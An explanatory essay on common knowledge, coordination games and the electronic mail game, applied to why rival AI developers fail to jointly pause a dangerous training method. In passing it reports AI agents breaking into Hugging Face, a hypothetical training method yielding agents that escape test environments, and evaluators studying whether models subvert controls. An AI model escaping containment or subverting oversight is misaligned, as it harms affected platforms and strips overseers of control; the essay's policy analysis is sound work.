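# Common knowledge and joint responses to AI incidents: why developers, regulators and evaluators may not act together on a shared warning

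## The question: why organisations that see the same warning may not act together

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and game theorists use the idea to explain how people act together, and why they sometimes fail to even when each is well informed and willing. It matters for AI safety because some precautions work only if several organisations take them at the same time, and many of those organisations are competitors.

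In a hypothetical case, two rival AI developers, A and B, use the same method to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. An evaluator (an organisation outside the developers that tests models or investigates their behaviour) finds that the method tends to produce agents that break out of their test environments, and it tells each developer. An escaped agent from either company can do the damage, so suspending the method protects everyone only if both developers suspend it. A developer that suspends alone falls behind its rival without gaining that protection. Both developers believe the warning, and each would suspend the method if the other did, but neither does.

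The case is fictional, but it resembles real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Signals, responses and two kinds of knowledge

The evaluator's warning is a safety signal, meaning evidence that an AI system has done or nearly done something dangerous, which could justify action by more than one organisation. Suspending the training method is a joint response, a protective action that works or is affordable only if several organisations take it together.

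Many sensible precautions are not joint responses in this sense. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI did not need anyone else's agreement to do that. Amodei makes the same distinction in his own plan. Anthropic committed by itself to letting outside evaluators work among its staff, while limits on the rate of AI progress need coordination across the industry. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, sets out a joint response in five steps. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities; a developer whose model fails pauses some of its research; the other developers hear of it and pause related work too; people analyse the danger and put precautions in place; and work resumes once it meets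 safety conditions. The proposal relies heavily on the third step. A developer that hears of the danger still has to decide whether to pause, and its decision may depend on what it expects the others to do.

That expectation separates mutual knowledge from common knowledge. Mutual knowledge means that everyone in a group knows a fact, though they may not know that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, and each thinks she is the only one who knows. Then one student tells the class that the instructor said he would be late again. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but his lateness is now common knowledge, meaning that each student knows that the others know about it, knows that they know she knows, and so on.

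Two confidential emails from the evaluator, one to A and one to B, give the developers mutual knowledge of the danger. If the evaluator instead puts both on one call and reads out the finding, it comes close to giving them common knowledge. (Robert Aumann's formal definition, from 1976, makes the difference exact.)

The upper layers matter to a company managing a training run because its decision can depend on what it expects another organisation to do. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a problem from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a couple lose each other in a department store and each must guess where the other will go. A and B face a similar problem. A should suspend only if it has a high enough expectation that B will, and B will suspend only if it has a high enough expectation that A will. A therefore has to consider what B expects of A, which depends on what B thinks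 A expects of B, and so on with no natural stopping point.

### What each organisation can see and do

A developer can see its own training runs and how its own agents behave, but not its rival's. The leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but each developer can stop only its own work.

Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In the autumn of 2026, developers began to give evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier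 models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors, on tighter terms than Anthropic's. Apollo's team of six has four months and what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access" to study, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised.

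One evaluator, METR, now works inside two rival developers, in almost the same position as the evaluator in the example. It can report and, within limits, publish. Amodei describes the job of embedded evaluators as checking that companies keep their commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess how models behave, but he does not include halting a training run.

A regulator can address every developer at once and, if the law gives it the power, order them all to stop, so no developer has to guess what the others will do. The main recent instrument in the United States has been weaker. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as voluntary commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project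 optimism and police yourselves." One agency's order also would not cover everything. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts regulators, infrastructure operators, private labs, cloud providers and civil society among the parties to a response, and finds that none has authority in every domain.

### The game

The severity of the problem, s, is each developer's net gain when both suspend the method. A developer that waits gets 0, whatever the other does. A developer that suspends alone gets s minus 10, because it loses ground worth 10 to its rival. In this example, a real incident has s = 4.

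| | B suspends | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A suspends** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −6, B gets 0 |
| **A waits** | A gets 0, B gets −6 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both developers suspend training (top left), a developer that resumes alone drops from 4 to 0. If both wait (bottom right), a developer that suspends alone drops from 0 to −6. Neither developer gains by changing its choice alone in either case, so both outcomes are stable (game theorists call them Nash equilibria). Both developers prefer the first outcome, but they can stay in the second indefinitely. This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to act if enough others act and to wait if they do not.

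How sure does A have to be? Let q be the probability A gives to B's suspending. If A suspends, it expects

4q + (−6)(1 − q) = 10q − 6.

If A waits, it gets 0 for certain. Suspending is at least as good only when 10q − 6 is at least 0, that is, when q is at least 0.6. For other severities the threshold is 1 − s/10, so A needs much less confidence to suspend when the danger is graver (only 0.2 when s = 8). The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the 10. But whenever acting alone is worse than waiting and acting together is better, there is some level of confidence below which a well-informed, well-meaning developer waits.

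Doubt about what the other party knows can be enough to push confidence below that level. Suppose A is certain that B has the evaluator's warning, but thinks there is an even chance that B believes A never received it. A developer that thinks its rival has not received the warning expects the rival to carry on training, so it waits. A can therefore put the probability that B will suspend at no more than 0.5. That is below 0.6, so A waits too, even though both companies know about the danger.

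The warning may also be a false alarm, in which case let s = −2. Each organisation then loses 2 if both suspend, and one that suspends alone gets −12, so waiting is best whatever the other does. This matters even when the incident is real, because A has to consider whether B thinks the warning is real.

Common knowledge of the danger does not guarantee a joint response. Even if it is common knowledge between A and B that s = 4, both waiting is still a stable outcome. Common knowledge that both will suspend would be enough for them to act together. Mengesha reaches a similar conclusion from the policy side, arguing that companies need to disclose how they would turn a warning into a decision, as well as which warnings would count. Otherwise, they will have the important conversations for the first time during a crisis.

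### Why it matters that this is not a prisoner's dilemma

Most people who write about the AI race use a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. It is by far the most famous one; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions a 2018 search that found 49,600 scholarly results for the name. Axios called the AI labs' position a classic case of it, arguing that everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but any lab that slows down alone risks defeat.

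Both halves of that description are true of A and B, but A and B are not in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) defines a prisoner's dilemma by two conditions. Each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, and all are better off if everyone cooperates than if nobody does. The example doesn't meet the first condition, because a developer that knows its rival will suspend does better by suspending too (4 against 0).

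It would hold if the payoffs changed so that, when A suspends alone, A's customers move to B and B gets 7 for waiting instead of 0. B would then prefer waiting whether A suspends (7 against 4) or waits (0 against −6), and the same goes for A. The only stable outcome is that both carry on training. Better information doesn't help here. If anything, a firm assurance that A will suspend makes waiting more attractive to B.

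The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of this that David Hume gave in 1740. Two farmers each need the other's help to bring in the corn, and their crops ripen at different times. The farmer whose corn ripens later realises that once she has helped her neighbour, he will have nothing more to gain from her and won't help in return. Because they understand each other perfectly, neither helps the other, and much of the corn rots.

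Which game AI developers are in probably depends on the step they are considering. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, maps races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, a coordination game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly argues that building nuclear weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma, while deciding whether to use them is, under a few assumptions, a stag hunt. By the same reasoning, suspending one dangerous training method that has decent substitutes looks more like a stag hunt, while slowing down across the board, with customers and investors watching, looks more like a prisoner's dilemma.

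### Four explanations for a failed joint response

Missing common knowledge is therefore one of several possible explanations for why organisations fail to act together on a warning. We would expect to find different evidence in the record for each explanation.

| Why the joint response failed | In the example | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Some party did not know | The warning reached A and never reached B | B's records hold no trace of the warning and B made no preparations; B's conduct changes once it learns of the danger |
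| All knew, but not commonly | Both have the warning; neither is sure that the other has it, believes it and will suspend | Both prepare to suspend, try to find out about each other, and wait; an open announcement that adds nothing about the danger sets both moving |
| Interests conflicted | B would rather keep training while A suspends | B carries on even after A openly commits to suspending; penalties change B's conduct and assurances do not |
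| The parties disagreed about what the signal meant | A reads the warning as s = 4, B as s = −2 | The companies' own assessments differ; an announcement starts an argument about the evidence, and further tests do more to end it than promises |

A failure to act together is a failure of common knowledge only if every organisation knew of the warning but it was not common knowledge among them. An open announcement is the most useful thing to watch for, since it should lead to joint action at once in that case and do little where interests conflict. The test is imperfect, because two companies that suspend after an announcement may have been in a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated more than the theory predicts. *The Tragedy of Productivity* reports that the researcher Dawes reviewed experiments and found that people in real dilemmas cooperate more when they have reason to believe that others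 will.

More than one explanation can also apply at once. Mengesha attributes weak preparation for AI crises partly to free-riding, because many share the benefits of caution while whoever slows down bears the disadvantages, and partly to doubt about how others will respond. Only free-riding is a conflict of interests, so a remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

Events in 2026 give some support to more than one explanation. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he supported it because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", which suggests that he, at least, thought this common knowledge was lacking.

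However, only a few people run the big companies, and they can talk to each other. *an easy coordination problem* names Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, all of whom say that AI poses a huge risk, and asks what would stop them if they decided together to pause. If doubt about one another were the only obstacle, talking should remove much of it.

On 12 September 2026 something like that conversation took place in public. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts that Amodei published his essay in the morning and that Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all publicly endorsed it within nine hours. That is about as close as an industry is likely to get to common knowledge of a general wish to slow down, but it was not common knowledge of a plan. The three replies that Berkowitz quotes contain no rate, no date and no method to suspend. Hassabis wrote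 that the details needed "working through", and Berkowitz wondered whether the four meant the same thing by "slow". Their interests also still conflicted. ABC News listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and pushback from President Trump among the obstacles.

Amodei thinks that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. In the example, a third developer that will keep training regardless lowers s for both A and B. If s falls below zero, A and B have nothing left to coordinate on, however well they understand each other.

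## Aumann's definition of common knowledge and what his theorem proves

Nobody could check the endless layers of common knowledge one at a time. The philosopher David Lewis in 1969 and the game theorist Robert Aumann in 1976 each found a short set of conditions that guarantees all of them at once. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a less famous author, Friedell, published a mathematical analysis before either.)

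### Lewis's account

Lewis started from something in the world that everyone can observe, such as the evaluator's call with A and B, and treated it as the basis of the common knowledge. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, set out his conditions formally. Applied to the call, they come to this:

- If the call takes place, each developer has reason to believe that it is taking place.
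- A developer with reason to believe that the call is taking place also has reason to believe that the other developer has such a reason.
- The call gives each developer reason to believe the finding.
- The developers share standards of reasoning, so each can expect the other to draw the same conclusions from the call.

Repeating one step produces the layers. A has reason to believe that B has reason to believe the call is happening. Since B reasons as A does, A also has reason to believe that B has reason to believe the finding. B can work out that A has reached this conclusion, and so on. Two confidential emails can't start this process, because the email A receives gives A no reason to believe that B received one.

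Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, emphasises that Lewis's central notion is having reason to believe something, which is different from knowing it. A and B need reasons for endlessly many thoughts, but they don't have to think them all. The finding may also be false, so a false alarm that the evaluator read out on the call would meet Lewis's conditions just as well. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate for this reason.

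### Aumann's definition

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge in a way that readers can check by hand. The definition starts with a list of every possible state of the world, exactly one of which is true. Each party has an information partition, which sorts the states into cells so that the party can't tell apart the states within a cell. An event is a set of states, and a party knows an event if it occurs in every state of the cell that contains the true state.

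Suppose one of A's agents may escape. If it does, A sends B a report, and B's system sends back a confirmation. Either message can get lost.

| State | What happened | States A considers possible | States B considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **w1** | No incident | w1 | w1, w2 |
| **w2** | Incident; report lost | w2, w3 | w1, w2 |
| **w3** | Incident; report received, confirmation lost | w2, w3 | w3, w4 |
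| **w4** | Incident; both messages received | w4 | w3, w4 |

A's partition is therefore {w1}, {w2, w3}, {w4}, and B's is {w1, w2}, {w3, w4}. A always knows whether there was an incident, but if it sends a report and no confirmation comes, it can't tell whether the report or the confirmation went missing. B knows only whether it received a report, and never finds out whether its confirmation arrived.

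Suppose the true state is w4, where both the report and the confirmation arrived. Both developers know of the incident. A knows that B knows because A has the confirmation, and B knows that A knows because A sent the report. But B can't rule out w3, where A would be unsure whether the report arrived, so B doesn't know that A knows that B knows. The incident is mutual knowledge, and so is the fact that it is mutual knowledge, but the next level of mutual knowledge is missing.

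Counting layers becomes tedious with more states, and Aumann's definition avoids it. The definition puts two states in the same group if they are linked by a chain of states in which at least one party can't tell each state from the next. B can't tell w4 from w3, A can't tell w3 from w2, and B can't tell w2 from w1, so all four states are in one group. These groups form the meet of the two partitions, also known as their finest common coarsening, which is the most detailed partition that never splits a cell of A's or of B's. An event is common knowledge when it contains the whole cell of the meet that holds the true state. Here that cell is {w1, w2, w3, w4}. It includes w1, where there was no incident, so the incident is not common knowledge at w4.

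Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, prove that this test gives the same answer as checking the endless list of layers. If the cell of the meet includes a state where the event doesn't happen, a chain of states connects the true state to that one, and at each step some party can't tell one state from the next. Some layer then fails. In the example, B can't rule out that A can't rule out that B can't rule out that nothing happened. If the event happens in every state in the cell, no such chain reaches a state where it doesn't, so every layer holds.

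Now suppose a regulator announces every incident to both developers at once. B would hear an announcement in w2 but not in w1, so it can tell the two states apart, and its partition becomes {w1}, {w2}, {w3, w4}. A's partition stays the same. The meet splits into {w1} and {w2, w3, w4}. The second cell is the event that there was an incident, so the incident is now common knowledge at w4.

The announcement changed only what B would have known in w2, a state that both developers already knew was not the true one. At w4, A knew the true state and B could not tell whether it was w3 or w4, both before and after the announcement.

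Announcing something everyone already knows can still lead people to act. In a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, several people are eating barbecued ribs, and two of them have sauce on their faces. Each of the two can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Both messy diners already knew that someone was messy, and neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that the other would have wiped their face if everyone else had looked clean, so their own face must be messy too. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could work this out, however many times the bell rang.

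### How strict the definition is

Aumann's definition may be stricter than people need in order to act together. Bozdag and Roy discuss a game show invented by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, in which two contestants see a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Each wins $1,000 if both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm, and a contestant who presses alone pays $100. Each can judge the height only to within some margin. For all the first contestant knows, the mast looks slightly shorter to the second, who may then think that it looks shorter still to the first, and so on, until the height being considered is below 100 cm. By Aumann's definition, it is therefore not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even if both contestants reason perfectly, yet pressing seems obviously right.

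Bozdag and Roy accept the argument and answer it with Lewis's account. A contestant can have good reason to believe that the mast is about 300 cm tall without ruling out every other height, and reasons of that kind can build up through successive layers without the chain undermining them. So the height can be public in Lewis's sense even though it isn't common knowledge in Aumann's.

The severity of an AI incident is also a matter of degree, and two companies reading the same logs will probably estimate it slightly differently. On the strict definition, they would almost never have common knowledge of how bad an incident was. The lack of common knowledge alone is therefore a poor explanation for a failure to act. The remaining doubt matters only if it is large enough to change someone's decision.

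### The agreement theorem

Aumann used his definition to prove a theorem about when two people can "agree to disagree". Two people have a common prior if they assign the same probability to every state before either learns anything private. Each then updates by Bayes' rule, which here means discarding the states outside their own cell and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. The probability each person then gives an event is their posterior for it. Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

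This short proof follows Bonanno and Nehring (1997), *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey of the literature that grew out of the theorem. Let E be the event and M the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Suppose that every cell has a positive prior probability, and that it is common knowledge that A's posterior for E is a and B's is b.

1. M consists of whole cells of A's partition. Call them C₁, C₂ and so on.
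2. Because A's posterior is common knowledge, it must be a in every one of these cells. So P(E and Cᵢ) = a × P(Cᵢ) for each of them.
3. Adding these equations up gives P(E and M) = a × P(M), so the probability of E given M is a.
4. M also consists of whole cells of B's partition, and the same sum gives the probability of E given M as b.
5. With one prior there is only one probability of E given M, so a = b.

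### How opinions converge

People who disagree usually start without common knowledge of each other's opinions, and they tell each other what they think and adjust. Suppose there are four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and a training method is dangerous in states 1 and 4. A's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4} and B's is {1, 2, 3}, {4}. The true state is 1. A can narrow the state to 1 or 2, so A puts the probability of danger at 1/2. B can narrow it to 1, 2 or 3, and the method is dangerous in only one of these, so B puts the probability at 1/3.

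- A says 1/2. It would have said that in any state, so B learns nothing.
- B says 1/3. In state 4 it would have said 1, so state 4 is out. A was already sure of that, and its opinion stays at 1/2.
- A says 1/2 again. This time B does learn something. If the state were 3, A would have been choosing between 3 and 4, would have struck out 4 after hearing B, and would now say 0. So state 3 is out too.
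- B is left with states 1 and 2, and says 1/2.

A never changed its mind, yet B learned something from hearing the same number twice.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior and their partitions are finite. They also showed that, for any n, there are cases where both people repeat the same conflicting opinions for n − 1 rounds and agree only in round n. So a few rounds in which neither company changes its opinion don't prove that either is being stubborn.

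Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, however. Bonanno and Nehring describe two scientists who initially give a proposition a probability of 75%. They run different experiments, report estimates of 12/14 and 15/21, revise them to 7/9 and 15/17, and finally agree on 7/9, or about 78%. The proposition is false, so their final estimate is slightly less accurate than their first.

They may also agree on an uncertain answer when their combined evidence would settle the question. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, imagine two firms, each of which knows only whether it is itself making a profit. Each estimates the probability that both are in the same position. If all four combinations are equally likely, each firm says 1/2 whatever its own accounts show. These estimates are equal and common knowledge from the start, so exchanging them teaches neither firm anything, although seeing each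 other's accounts would answer the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, because with almost any prior, two people who exchange opinions once reach the answer they would have reached by pooling their information. But this requires each side to infer the other's evidence from an exact probability. I expect real companies would do this badly, which is a reason for them to share logs as well as conclusions.

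Bonanno and Nehring report Parikh and Krasucki's finding that a group of more than two people may never agree if they share their opinions in private, two at a time, even with reasonable rules about who talks to whom. Several developers that compare notes only in pairs could also fail to agree.

### What a lasting disagreement shows

Suppose that A has said openly for months that the method is probably dangerous, and B has said just as openly that it is probably safe. It is tempting to conclude that they lack common knowledge. But if each has heard the other and both are sincere, their disagreement is itself common knowledge. What the theorem implies is that one of its assumptions fails: they started from different priors, or at least one of them isn't updating as a Bayesian would. (Developers whose published policies set different thresholds for danger may disagree about what to do, too,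 but that's a separate matter from the probability of harm.)

Most critics of the theorem object to its assumption of a common prior. Aumann defended the assumption by saying that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only", so two rational people with exactly the same evidence would have nothing to disagree about. The economist Stephen Morris used the theorem to argue against the assumption. With common priors, people could never disagree publicly about anything, but apparently rational people do so all the time, so he concluded that a theory that assumes common priors will miss important features of the world. Betting raises a similar difficulty, since two risk-neutral people with a common prior could never both openly expect to profit from the same bet.

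Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that Morris's argument needs more than a common prior. Aumann's proof also relies on four things being common knowledge: which prior the two people share, that each updates by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that each updates only on truths. Lederman can weaken any one of these assumptions and construct a case in which two people share a prior and still openly disagree. In these cases both people share the prior, update correctly and have true evidence, but they don't have common knowledge of all this. Aumann's defence is a reason to think that rational people share a prior, but not that they have common knowledge of which one it is.

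I find this persuasive. It means an open dispute between A and B wouldn't even show that their priors differ. They might disagree just because B can't rule out that A has been relying on a false report.

Lederman mentions two other replies to Morris and sets them aside. The first is that people who keep disagreeing in public are irrational. That would count scientists who have argued over a theory for decades and jurors at the end of a long trial as irrational, though they are about as careful with evidence as people get. The second, which Lederman considers more promising, is that people who disagree in public lack common knowledge of each other's opinions. This seems especially plausible for companies, whose public statements about an incident may not match what their staff believe.

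A more radical objection is that the common prior may be meaningless. The term suggests an earlier time when both parties had the same information and opinions, before each learned something private, but A and B have no such past. The economists Gul, Dekel and Lipman argued that when there was no such time, the states other than the true one are only a device for describing what people believe about each other's beliefs. Gul wrote that if we accepted a common prior in that setting, "we do not know what it is that we would be accepting".

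Bonanno and Nehring try to give the common prior a meaning that doesn't require anyone to imagine an earlier time. They show that a weak form of it holds exactly when the two people have no open disagreement about any of a broad class of features of their beliefs, including probabilities, expected values and the best action to take. But if a common prior is more or less the absence of open disagreement, then saying that two laboratories disagree because they have no common prior explains very little, and one would still have to ask what they disagree about and why.

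The use of partitions is a less serious weakness. Partitions imply that a party that doesn't know something always knows that it doesn't, which is a strong assumption about a company that may never have considered that its rival could have an incident. Samet (1990) proved in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree* that the theorem still holds without this assumption.

### From opinions to joint action

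The agreement theorem is about beliefs, and A and B could agree completely about the danger and still both wait.

Cave and Bacharach independently worked out a version of the theorem for decisions in the 1980s. For example, two detectives from the same police school investigate a murder separately and are not allowed to share clues. The night before they have to report, they tell each other whom they plan to arrest. Since they learned the same way of making decisions from clues, they will arrest the same person.

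Moses and Nachum found a flaw in this. In their example, detectives investigating three suspects, A, B and C, follow the same rule. A detective who has cleared exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and a detective who has cleared nobody arrests nobody. Columbo has cleared C and plans to arrest A. Maigret has cleared nobody. He hears Columbo's plan and works out that Columbo has cleared either B or C, but he can't tell which, so he still arrests nobody. The two detectives follow the same rule and know each other's plans, but they openly do different things.

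Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree*, repaired the theorem with a different condition. If you know that a colleague knows at least as much as you do, and you know what they have decided, you decide the same. (Maigret breaks this condition, since he knows that Columbo is at least as well informed.) Aumann and Hart offer another repair in *Agreeing on Decisions*. Even the repaired theorem is of limited use here. If A and B are like-minded in the required sense, it rules out A openly planning to suspend while B openly plans to wait, but it allows both to openly plan to wait.

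The definition of common knowledge is much more useful for explaining why joint action fails. In the lost-messages example, say A and B want a plan under which neither ever suspends training alone and neither ever suspends when there was no incident. If the plan has both suspend at w4, B must also suspend at w3, because it can't tell the two apart. A must then suspend at w3 to avoid leaving B on its own, and since A can't tell w3 from w2, it must suspend at w2 as well. B would have to join it there. But B can't tell w2 from w1, so B would also suspend at w1, when there was no incident. The only plan that meets both conditions is never to suspend.

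These are the same links that built the meet, so the result holds for any set of partitions. If parties will act only together, and only when an event has happened, they can act only when the event is common knowledge. Once the regulator announces incidents, the chain stops at w2, and A and B can suspend after every incident and at no other time.

Real developers would presumably accept some risk of suspending alone. With the payoffs used earlier, A needed to be only 60% sure that B would also suspend. The economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to test whether this tolerance makes the last missing confirmation unimportant.

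## Why messages and confirmations can fail to produce joint action

Rubinstein's game is closely related to an older computer science puzzle in which neither party accepts any risk of acting alone. Considering that puzzle first makes it easier to see what changes when the parties tolerate some risk.

### The coordinated attack problem

In a problem Jim Gray introduced in 1978, two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured.

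In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) describe two generals who can't coordinate an attack even when every message gets through. General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the message arrives. A can't tell that it arrived, so A won't attack without a confirmation. B sends one, and it arrives too. But B can't tell that it arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it, so B needs a confirmation of the confirmation. Each further confirmation leaves its sender with the same uncertainty, however many messages the generals exchange.

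When messages can be lost, the only plan that guarantees the generals attack together or not at all is one under which they never attack. If they did attack under a plan with this guarantee, there would be a smallest number of delivered messages after which they attack. That number can't be zero, because generals who have heard nothing from each other stay put. The general who sent the last of those messages doesn't know whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. The plan guarantees that the other general would then attack too. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

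Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if a channel may lose any message, messages sent through it cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. (Two people with a shared clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but they need no messages for this.) Each delivered message adds at most one layer of knowledge, and common knowledge needs infinitely many. Even if the attacks need not be simultaneous, no plan can guarantee that when one general attacks the other will eventually follow, though a plan can make this very likely.

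### Deadlines and clocks

Common knowledge can be impossible to achieve even when every message arrives. Suppose A's report always reaches B either at once or exactly one hour later, and has no timestamp. An hour after sending it, A is sure that B has it. B can't tell whether the report was delayed, so B must wait an hour after receiving it to be sure that A is sure. Since B may have received it an hour late, A must wait two hours after sending it to be sure that B has reached that point. Each further round of "A knows that B knows" takes another hour, and common knowledge would require infinitely many rounds.

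A timestamp on the report solves this. If A and B share a clock, both know that delivery takes at most an hour, and the report states that A sent it at noon, then at one o'clock it is common knowledge that A sent it. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) gives a similar example, in which WikiLeaks sends a secret to the *New York Times* and *El País* over channels with known time limits. Ten time units after the secret comes out, both limits have passed, and the papers have common knowledge of it because they can work out every layer of what each knows about the other's knowledge from the limits alone.

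Real clocks never agree perfectly, so Halpern and Moses define weaker states that real systems can reach.

| State of knowledge | When the parties learn the fact | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Common knowledge** | All at exactly the same moment | Act simultaneously |
| **Common knowledge within an interval** | All within, say, an hour of one another | Act within an hour of one another |
| **Eventual common knowledge** | All sooner or later, with no time limit | All act sooner or later |
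| **Timestamped common knowledge** | Each by a stated time on its own clock | Each act at that time on its own clock |

Timestamped knowledge seems most useful for AI developers. If they agree to suspend a training method at nine on the Monday after any report, none of them needs to know when the others opened it. But the weaker states of knowledge still depend on reports arriving. If a report can go missing, A can't tell from the deadline whether B has seen it.

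Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, think the standard definition is at fault. Taken strictly, it implies that nothing people say on a video call becomes common knowledge, because the delay on the line varies slightly. The evaluator's call with A and B wouldn't create common knowledge either. Their alternative ties each party's knowledge to an event instead of a moment: when A sends the report, it knows that B will know, on receiving it, that A knew when sending it, and so on. On this definition, even a carrier pigeon that takes seven or eight hours creates common knowledge, if pigeons always arrive. But in the electronic mail game, where messages can disappear, Gonczarowski and Moses accept that common knowledge is missing in every useful sense.

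### The electronic mail game

With the running payoffs, developer A will suspend even if it is only 60% sure that B will too. If the parties simply followed orders, a 1% risk of losing a message would make little difference. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, show that obedient generals with a reliable enough messenger should attack as soon as one message has gone out, and that they will almost always succeed. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, looked at parties that decide for themselves after seeing which messages arrived.

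In a version for A and B, there is a 0.3 chance of a real incident, with s = 4. Otherwise s = −2, as in a false alarm. Only A knows which it is. If the incident is real, the developers' computers automatically exchange messages. A's sends a report, B's confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each developer then sees how many messages its own computer sent and decides whether to suspend.

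| Messages sent by A, B | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **0, 0** | No incident | 0.7 |
| **1, 0** | Incident; A's report went missing | 0.003 |
| **1, 1** | Report arrived; B's confirmation went missing | 0.00297 |
| **2, 1** | Confirmation arrived; A's reply went missing | 0.00294 |
| **2, 2** | Reply arrived; B's next confirmation went missing | 0.00291 |

The table continues without end. To find out what the developers do, start at the top.

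1. If there is no incident, A waits, because suspending loses at least 2 whatever B does.
2. If B has received nothing, it gives a probability of 0.7/0.703, or 99.6%, to there being no incident. A would be waiting in that case, and B would lose 12 by suspending. So B waits.
3. Suppose there is an incident and A has received no confirmation. Either A's report went missing or B's confirmation did. The odds are 0.003 to 0.00297, so A puts 0.5025 on its own report having gone missing, in which case B waits. Even if B were certain to suspend in the other case, suspending would be worth only 0.4975 × 4 − 0.5025 × 6 = −1.03 to A. So A waits.
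4. Suppose B has received the report but no reply to its confirmation. It puts 0.5025 on the confirmation having gone missing. A would then be in the position described in step 3, and would wait. B's sum is the same as A's, so B waits.

The calculation in step 4 applies to every later message too, so neither developer ever suspends training. When the incident is real, an average of 99 messages arrive before one goes missing. By then each developer knows about the incident, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers, yet both keep training. In *Rubinstein's Proof*, Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022) apply the same induction to two people who gain 2 by acting together and lose 4 by acting alone, and find that they never act either.

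A more reliable network doesn't help. If the chance of losing a message is ε, a sender that gets no reply assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to its own message having been lost, which is more than half however small ε is. Even if only one message in a million were lost, suspending without a reply would still be worth about −1 at best.

### Which features do the damage

The induction depends on how much a developer loses by acting alone compared with what it gains from joint action. If the incident is worse, with s = 6, a developer that suspends alone now loses 4, so it needs only 40% confidence that its rival will suspend too. If B suspends whenever it has the report, A's 49.75% confidence is enough, and A's expected gain from suspending without a confirmation is 0.4975 × 6 − 0.5025 × 4 = 0.97. Once B has the report, it knows that A will suspend and gains 6 by joining in. Both developers acting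 on the first message is therefore an equilibrium. This holds when s is above about 5.03, roughly half the ground that a lone suspender loses to its rival.

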